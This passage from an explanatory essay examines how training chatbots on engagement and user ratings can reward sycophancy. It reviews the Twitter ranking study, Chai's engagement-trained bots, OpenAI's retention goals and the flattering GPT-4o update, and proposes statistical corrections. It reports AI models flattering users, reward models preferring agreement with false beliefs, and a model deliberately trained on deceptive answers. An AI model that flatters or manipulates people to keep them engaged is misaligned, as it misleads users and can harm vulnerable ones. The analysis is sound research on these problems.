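Moreishness isn't always bad, because a funny explanation can be both more tempting and more valuable than a dull one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit to users if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Their basic model is designed for feeds, where the next post appears automatically. Chatbot users have to write their next message, which gives them a chance to reflect on whether to continue. But if every answer ends with an offer to do something else, the user only has to type "yes", which makes the chat more like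 a feed.

### What Twitter's ranking showed and what users wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a direct test of whether engagement matches what people say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the person about every tweet.

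The results below compare the algorithm's choices with the newest tweets, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but liked its political choices less than the newest political tweets. If the answers followed a bell curve, a political tweet chosen by the algorithm would be rated higher than one of the newest about 45 percent of the time. The tweets it chose also expressed more hostility towards the other political side and left readers with a worse opinion of that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, even though it chose political tweets they liked less.

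Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person said they wanted to see them. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So what people say they want is also an imperfect measure of what benefits them, at least if hearing from opponents does them some good.

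The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study covered just over two weeks, so it can't show whether the ranking changed anyone's opinions for long. But as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, a small average gain hid a loss, in this case for political tweets.

### Chai's chatbots, trained to keep people talking

The clearest published example of the direct route comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained reward models on what the app's users did after each reply. The chatbot, which used the now very old GPT-J model, wrote four possible replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send.

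Irvine and colleagues tried different labels. One recorded whether the user kept chatting, and another whether the user accepted the reply without pressing a button to get a different one. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
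|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

With more training data and other adjustments, the team lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent. But the label that lengthened conversations least increased retention about twice as much as the one that lengthened them most. The margins of error are around 4.5 points, so this difference is probably real, while the one between the last two rows may not be. Rejecting a reply is similar to giving it a thumbs-down, which suggests that avoiding replies people dislike can improve retention more than encouraging people to continue the conversation.

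Chai also asked users to rate 5 percent of replies from one to four stars, and 84 percent of these ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7 percent. One that predicted whether it would get four stars lengthened them by only 1.2 percent, which was within the margin of error. Four-star ratings were so common that they may have been a poor guide to which replies people found interesting.

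The researchers assumed that people who kept talking and came back were enjoying themselves. They didn't ask whether users slept less, saw their friends less or wished they had stopped earlier, so the experiment shows that engagement is easy to increase, but not how this affected users.

### ChatGPT and the people who come back

In early 2023, OpenAI started tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this was controversial inside the company, which had judged its work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. That month's sycophantic update did well on this measure, but some staff thought it did too much to keep conversations going.

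GPT-4o's popularity also affected how OpenAI trained later updates, which is another example of the indirect route. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that OpenAI had trained the model heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. According to ziyunli's notes on the article, early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model so much that engineers kept relying on the method. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

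OpenAI says it isn't trying to hold people's attention. In August 2025, it wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It also said it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) goes further: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

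A company can make these statements and still care a lot about engagement, because retention isn't the same as time spent. In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI also missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). A company can meet such goals by making its product more useful or by making it friendlier than is good for some people, and the number of daily users doesn't show which it has done.

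Advertising could strengthen the incentive to lengthen visits. A subscriber pays the same for one question a day as for a hundred, so a company funded by subscriptions mainly needs people to keep finding the product worth paying for. OpenAI planned to put ads below ChatGPT's answers, and more answers leave more room for ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes a test on the free and cheapest plans. The promise not to optimize for time spent therefore matters more now, but outsiders cannot check it.

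### Heavy use and well-being

In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Talking to ChatGPT aloud instead of typing made no difference.

The study is a warning about engagement as a goal, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, and some of them might have felt worse without it. Some OpenAI staff also thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The study's researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions, but OpenAI didn't add such reminders until months later, in August 2025.

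Individual cases give more direct evidence of harm. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from such cases how common the problem is, or how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI's analysis of a sample of conversations found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent of users, which would be about 1.2 million people. If these people come back every day, they count as successes in the company's retention figures.

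### Do people come back because it helps them?

Most people who return to a tool do so because it works. Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports this. In the model, impulse can lengthen a visit, but a person's reflective side decides whether to visit at all, so a product that wastes too much of people's time will lose them. Chai's results also suggest that replies people don't reject bring them back more than replies that just keep them talking. If people tire of flattery, training for retention would penalize it, whereas training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward it every time.

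This is a good argument for preferring retention to time spent, but it depends on how long the company waits before measuring retention. In an invented example, 36 percent of new users return to a flattering chatbot after a week and 30 percent return to an honest one. Each week after that, the flattering chatbot loses 8 percent of its remaining users and the honest one loses 5 percent. A two-week test would favour the flattering chatbot. The honest one would overtake it by about week 7, and by week 21 it would have kept 10.8 percent of its users, compared with 6.8 percent for the flattering one.

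It is uncertain whether people tire of flattery. Chai's advantage in retention kept growing throughout the 30 days, so users hadn't yet tired of the more engaging replies, but the team didn't measure how flattering those replies were. Some GPT-4o users stayed loyal to it until OpenAI retired it. The argument also assumes that people can tell whether a chatbot is doing them good. Someone who has come to believe a false accusation against a friend may return every day because they are grateful for the chatbot's support.

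Several kinds of evidence could help to settle the question, most of which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest for social media:

| Evidence | If people return because they benefit | If habit keeps them there |
|---|---|---|
| How satisfied people are after long visits | At least as satisfied as after short ones | Less satisfied |
| How long they had wanted to stay | About as long as they did | Much less |
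| What they do when a reminder suggests a break | Mostly carry on | Often leave |
| How many people visit as visits get longer | More | Fewer |

OpenAI already shows reminders to take a break, so it could compare people who see them with a random group who don't. A user who leaves after a reminder might just have lost their train of thought, but if many left and were glad they did, that would be good evidence that they had stayed too long.

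None of these tests would catch the user with the false accusation, who is satisfied, stays as long as intended and ignores the reminder. To find such cases, researchers would have to look at what happens in people's lives. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. A similar trial could ask randomly chosen heavy users to cut down on a chatbot for a few months, then compare their moods, friendships and finances with those of people who didn't. To test flattery, a company could randomly assign people a more or less flattering version and follow them for at least six months. Retention would be a reasonable training target if the less flattering version kept more users and left them better off. If the flattering version kept more users but left them worse off, waiting longer to measure retention would not fix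 the problem.

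## Ways to correct or replace the ratings

Statisticians have several ways to correct selection bias in ratings. Measurement bias is harder to remove, because a company needs evidence about an answer's quality from someone other than the user who liked it.

### Dividing by the rating rate

Inverse propensity weighting corrects selection bias by letting each rating stand for similar experiences that nobody rated. If 1 percent of satisfied users rate an answer, each thumbs-up counts as 100 satisfied users. The estimated share of satisfied users is

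$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{rated}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $y_i$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and $p_i$ is the rating propensity for that conversation.

In the earlier example of an accurate and an agreeable style, the agreeable one got better ratings although it satisfied fewer users. Dividing the counts by the true rating rates restores the right order:

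| | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate style | 80 ÷ 0.01 = 8,000 | 60 ÷ 0.03 = 2,000 | 80% |
| Agreeable style | 130 ÷ 0.02 = 6,500 | 35 ÷ 0.01 = 3,500 | 65% |

The correction works here because the example supplies the rating rates. A real company would know only that 10,000 conversations in the accurate style produced 80 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Very different levels of satisfaction fit those counts exactly:

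| Share satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.75% |

Collecting more ratings would not help, because all three rows predict the same proportions for any number of conversations. *Boosting prediction with data missing not at random* (2025) describes the general problem. If people's decision to respond depends on the answer they would have given, researchers can't determine both the response rates and the missing answers from the data alone.

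Guessing the rates is risky. If the company thought that 1.25 percent of satisfied users rated the accurate style, when only 1 percent did, it would estimate that 64 percent of users were satisfied with that style and would rank it below the agreeable one.

Small propensities also make the estimate noisy, because a few ratings count for many users. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes clipping, which limits how much any single rating can count, as a partial remedy. But clipping can bring back the original error. If no rating could count for more than 50 users, estimated satisfaction would be 40 percent for the accurate style and 65 percent for the agreeable one.

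### Inviting users at random

A company can estimate the rating rates if it also has a small random sample of opinions. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), a paper on correcting bias in recommendation systems, does this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rated} \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{rated})\,P(\text{rated})}{P(y)}$$

The ordinary ratings provide every number needed to calculate the rating rate except $P(y)$, the share of all users who would give the rating $y$. For the accurate style, 57.1 percent of ratings are positive, 1.4 percent of conversations have a rating, and a random sample would show that about 80 percent of users are satisfied. The rating rate for satisfied users is therefore $0.571 \times 0.014 / 0.80$, or about 1 percent.

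The random sample is useful even without the weights. Suppose the company invites 500 randomly chosen users of each style to rate an answer, and all of them do. The 95 percent margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points for the accurate style and 4.2 for the agreeable one. With a true gap of 15 points, the company would almost certainly rank the styles correctly using these 1,000 ratings, which it could not do with any number of ordinary ratings.

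A thousand answers are too few to train a reward model, though. Meta used a million examples to train one on heart reactions. Because unbiased ratings are expensive and scarce, *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small sample of them to correct a model trained on many biased ratings.

The larger problem is that many people ignore invitations. Suppose that only 60 percent of the 500 invited users of the accurate style respond, and 80 percent of those are satisfied. The company then has 240 satisfied users, 60 dissatisfied ones and 200 it knows nothing about. If all 200 were dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would be 48 percent, and if all were satisfied, it would be 88 percent. In general, if a share $r$ responds and a share $s$ of those people are satisfied, then

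$$rs \;\le\; a \;\le\; rs + (1-r)$$

The range is 40 points wide here because 40 percent of the people invited didn't respond. Inviting a million people would reduce random error but leave the range just as wide.

With the same response rate and 65 percent satisfaction among those who respond, the range for the agreeable style is 39 to 79 percent, so the company can't be sure which style is better. The two ranges would stop overlapping only if more than 87 percent of the invited users responded. In Karaman's hotel study, about 2 percent of guests answered the satisfaction survey. At that rate, if 80 percent of respondents were satisfied, overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 1.6 to 99.6 percent.

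These ranges are worst cases, and a company can narrow them with assumptions. If, for each style, satisfaction among silent users is within 15 points of satisfaction among those who responded, the ranges shrink to 74–86 percent for the accurate style and 59–71 percent for the agreeable one. The ranges no longer overlap, so if the assumption is right, the accurate style is better. The company could test the assumption by following up with some of the silent users. Some will still refuse, and people who are forced to rate may do so inaccurately, as *Efficient moment calculations for variance components in large unbalanced crossed random effects* (2016) warns.

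*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes using measurements made by an AI as a newer source of evidence about missing ratings. For example, a language model could read the conversations of users who left no rating and estimate how satisfied each person was. Its estimates would also contain errors, especially if it mistook politeness for satisfaction.

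### Counting silence against the seller

eBay tried a simpler correction that needs no invitations. Hui and colleagues cite Nosko and Tadelis (2015) for the finding that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those without a rating. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. Both score 99 percent on the usual measure. If one made 120 sales and the other 200, their scores on the new measure are 82.5 and 49.5 percent.

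Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure in a field experiment on eBay. For a randomly chosen group of buyers, the site displayed sellers who scored well on it more prominently in search results. Those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again, which suggests that buyers' not leaving feedback contained information about sellers that was missing from the published scores.

The measure equals $a \times p_+$, the share of customers who are satisfied times the share of those who leave a rating. Differences in how often dissatisfied customers rate therefore don't bias it, but it ranks sellers correctly only if their satisfied customers are about equally likely to leave a rating. That is plausible for two sellers of similar coins but not true of the two styles of answer, where the agreeable style still wins because its satisfied users rate twice as often.

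Silence is also much less informative when almost everyone is silent. Dellarocas and Wood's estimates imply that about 21 percent of all eBay buyers were dissatisfied, compared with about 44 percent of those who stayed silent when the seller hadn't yet posted a rating. In the chatbot example, the company learns almost nothing when a user clicks neither button, because 19.7 percent of silent users of the accurate style are dissatisfied, compared with 20 percent of all users of that style.

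### Treating silence as uncertain

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several corrections on reward models. The paper's own method, ImplicitRM, is for signals such as copying an answer, where the company sees approval but never explicit disapproval. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are in the habit of copying that sort of answer. For example, people often copy a factual answer they like but rarely copy a friendly chat.

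ImplicitRM estimates two probabilities for each answer: that the user likes it, and that the user would act on that liking. Suppose these are 60 and 10 percent, and the user doesn't copy the answer. The probability that the user liked it anyway is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 57\%$$

The reward model then treats the silence as 57 percent approval and 43 percent disapproval, whereas a simpler method would record it as disapproval. Training alternates between updating these estimates and updating the model.

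To test this, the team took three public datasets in which every answer already had a score, and hid most of the scores to imitate users who seldom respond. The table shows how much of the variation in the true scores each reward model explained, where 1 would be perfect:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as disapproval | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
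| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain propensity weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and barely helped on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods were designed for explicit ratings, and here they still counted every unmarked answer as disliked. ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets. It also takes fairly little compute, since it trains only a small network on top of an existing model. The team then used the reward models to train a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.93 on a test of safe behaviour with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with the uncorrected reward model.

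These gains may not carry over to thumbs data. In a test of different response rates, at least 10 percent of satisfied users responded, whereas only about one in a thousand of Meta's messages received a heart. The method also depends on unknown rates. A 2 percent chance of copying could mean that 80 percent of users like the answer and 2.5 percent of those copy it, or that 40 percent like it and 5 percent of those copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of these probabilities are right, but a company would need a random sample to check the estimates.

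### When everyone answers honestly

Weighting, random invitations and counting silence all try to recover the ratings that a company would have if everyone responded. If users like flattery, those complete ratings will favour it too. Suppose that 10,000 people use an honest chatbot, 10,000 use a flattering one, and every one of them gives a truthful rating:

| | Honest version | Flattering version |
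|---|---|---|
| Users who approve | 80% | 88% |
| Answers that experts judge sound | 75% | 60% |

These ratings have no selection bias, but a company that relied on them would release the worse version. With 10,000 ratings for each, it would also be very confident in its choice. ImplicitRM has the same limitation, because it assumes that anyone who copies an answer really prefers it.

### Checking answers independently

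The experts in this example could correct the mistake with a fairly small sample. Checking 500 random answers from each version, at ten minutes per answer, would take about 167 hours and measure each version's quality to within about four percentage points. Like Amazon Vine reviewers, the experts have no stake in the maker's success.

Expert checks have limits too. An expert can tell whether a tax rule is stated correctly, but may be no better than the user at judging whether the user's partner is manipulative. Ratings collected after the outcome is known can help with advice that soon proves right or wrong.

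A company can reduce the cost by having a language model look for one known kind of misleading rating. Peng and colleagues did this when they searched the negative feedback for complaints about justified refusals. Correcting those few labels helped with refusals but made the reward model worse at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests, so even a well-chosen check can overcorrect.

Han and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They used a small safety classifier to filter the heart data, but this barely reduced the reward model's bias against justified refusals. This may be because most of the bias came from good refusals that received no hearts, and a filter can remove hearts from unsafe answers but can't add missing ones. The team abandoned major filtering and relied on a separate safety reward.

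### A threshold instead of a weighted sum

Meta combined its scores for helpfulness, safety and approval in a weighted sum, so a high enough approval score could make up for a loss of helpfulness. A company could instead require every answer to pass a quality check and use approval only to choose among the answers that pass.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to live off day trading, which the user's savings can't support. The chatbot writes three answers, and an independent checker scores their quality:

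| Answer | Quality | Predicted approval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt warning | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.650 |
| Kind warning | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| Enthusiastic encouragement | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.775 |

The encouragement wins with equal weights, but a quality threshold of 0.80 rules it out, and the kind warning then beats the blunt one on approval. Approval still influences the chatbot's tone, which users are well placed to judge, but it can't make up for bad advice. The company could also fix this case by reducing approval's share of the weight below about 42 percent, but it would have to guess in advance how much approval bad advice can get.

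A threshold also has drawbacks. It ignores differences in quality above the line, so an answer with quality 0.81 and approval 0.70 would beat one with quality 0.99 and approval 0.65. The weighted sum would choose the better answer here. If no answer passes, the company needs another rule, such as choosing the one with the highest quality.

The checker's mistakes also matter more as training selects more strongly for approval. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are flattering but wrong, and these always earn the most approval. The checker passes every good answer and 5 percent of the bad ones. If the company generates four answers and picks the most approved one that passes, it chooses a bad one about 10 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent without the checker. With 64 answers, it chooses a bad one about 80 percent of the time, because at least one is likely to pass. The company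 would need a better checker or gentler training to keep the benefit.

No published experiment appears to have compared a threshold with a weighted sum for training on user approval, so the case for thresholds rests on this kind of reasoning.

### Correcting the reward model

Engineers can also try to remove a known bias from a reward model after training it. Fein and colleagues' method for correcting length bias, which subtracts one direction from the model's internal representation of an answer, also worked on two other biases. One was a tendency to score answers lower when they expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer began by admitting that the writer wasn't entirely sure, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. The other was a tendency to score answers higher when they appeared in a particular position in a list.

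Correcting all three biases at once required no retraining and reduced average accuracy on a general test only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. In one test of the length correction, 293 prompts were enough to find the direction to remove. The method worked for superficial biases, including some that would lower an assistant's score for admitting doubt, but not for sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective correction. When a user's message contains a false belief, they subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with it:

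$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

Here $\eta$ is the strength of training, as before, and each $m$ is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over answers of that kind, where $r$ is the reward. In the earlier example of a few unusually charming answers, strong training raised agreement from 50 to 85 percent. The formula gives a penalty of 0.88, which would hold agreement at 50 percent. With light training, agreement would have fallen even without a penalty, so the penalty is zero.

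Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change, in a precise mathematical sense, that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but it doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model started with. They didn't test the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers.

The penalty depends on a detector that can recognise both the user's mistake and the assistant's agreement with it. Agreement is often subtle, for example when an answer mentions only facts that support the user's view. If the detector misses some kinds of agreement, training can teach the assistant to agree in those ways instead.

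### Rewarding people for honest ratings

Some ratings are inaccurate because the rater was careless or dishonest. Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. It scores each person by how much their report helps predict other people's reports, on the theory that honest reports are related because they describe the same thing.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models' answers. A small model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer twice, with and without seeing another's. The participant whose answer it saw earns

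$$\log P(A_{\text{target}} \mid A_{\text{source}}) - \log P(A_{\text{target}})$$

If seeing an honest answer raises the expert's probability for the other participant's answer from 25 to 50 percent, the score is 0.69. If seeing a misleading answer lowers it from 25 to 20 percent, the score is −0.22.

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, in which one answer had scored well on peer prediction and the other badly. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Peer prediction also worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. They estimate that an evaluation on about 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor with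 peer prediction, compared with 10 to 30 hours with an ordinary model judge.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, address a problem with paying people based on such scores. Many schemes make honesty the best way to raise a rater's average score, but a company might pay a bonus only to people who score above a certain level. A rater could then have a better chance of earning the bonus by using a dishonest strategy with more variable scores. They designed a scheme for choices between two options in which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score.

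Peer prediction suits paid annotators better than ordinary users, because it needs several people to judge the same thing, and most chatbot answers have only one reader. It would also do little about flattery, because if most people enjoy a compliment, a thumbs-up for it is honest and predicts other people's ratings well. Qiu and colleagues say that preventing participants from colluding needs more research.

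### Using ratings to find faults

A company can also stop using ratings as a reward and use them to find possible errors instead. Suppose 40 users give a thumbs-down to answers about pension contributions. An engineer reads the conversations and finds that the chatbot is quoting last year's limit. The engineer uses the official limit, not the ratings, to correct the information, then adds the question to a set of tests. If the users were just annoyed by a correct answer, the engineer changes nothing.

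Selection bias does less damage here, because a wrong pension limit is wrong even if an unusual group of users reported it. But ratings can't show how common a fault is, and neither can automatic tools for finding complaints in conversations. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36 percent of the messages that contained any, though that may be enough to reveal a recurring fault.

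A company can also use complaints to test its explanations for why users are unhappy. Liu and colleagues checked whether users complained because the chatbot had refused their requests, and found that most complaints had another cause. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of replies in both collections of conversations, and that share differed little between replies that drew complaints, praise or neither.

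The team also found that fixing what one user complained about may not produce a better answer for others. They had a stronger model rewrite answers from LMSYS that had drawn complaints, once using the complaint and once from scratch. A reward model given the complaint preferred the complaint-based rewrites in 48 percent of comparisons. Given only the original request, it preferred them in 19 percent. A complaint may reveal a wish that the user hadn't mentioned, which is useful for understanding that user but a poor guide to answering the same question from someone else.

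Users won't give a thumbs-down to faults they enjoy, so a company also needs experts to read a random sample of the answers that got a thumbs-up. This takes much more staff time than training on the ratings automatically. The company also has to be careful about rewarding the team for reducing the number of thumbs-down, because the quickest way to do that may be to make the chatbot more agreeable, which would turn the ratings into a training target again.
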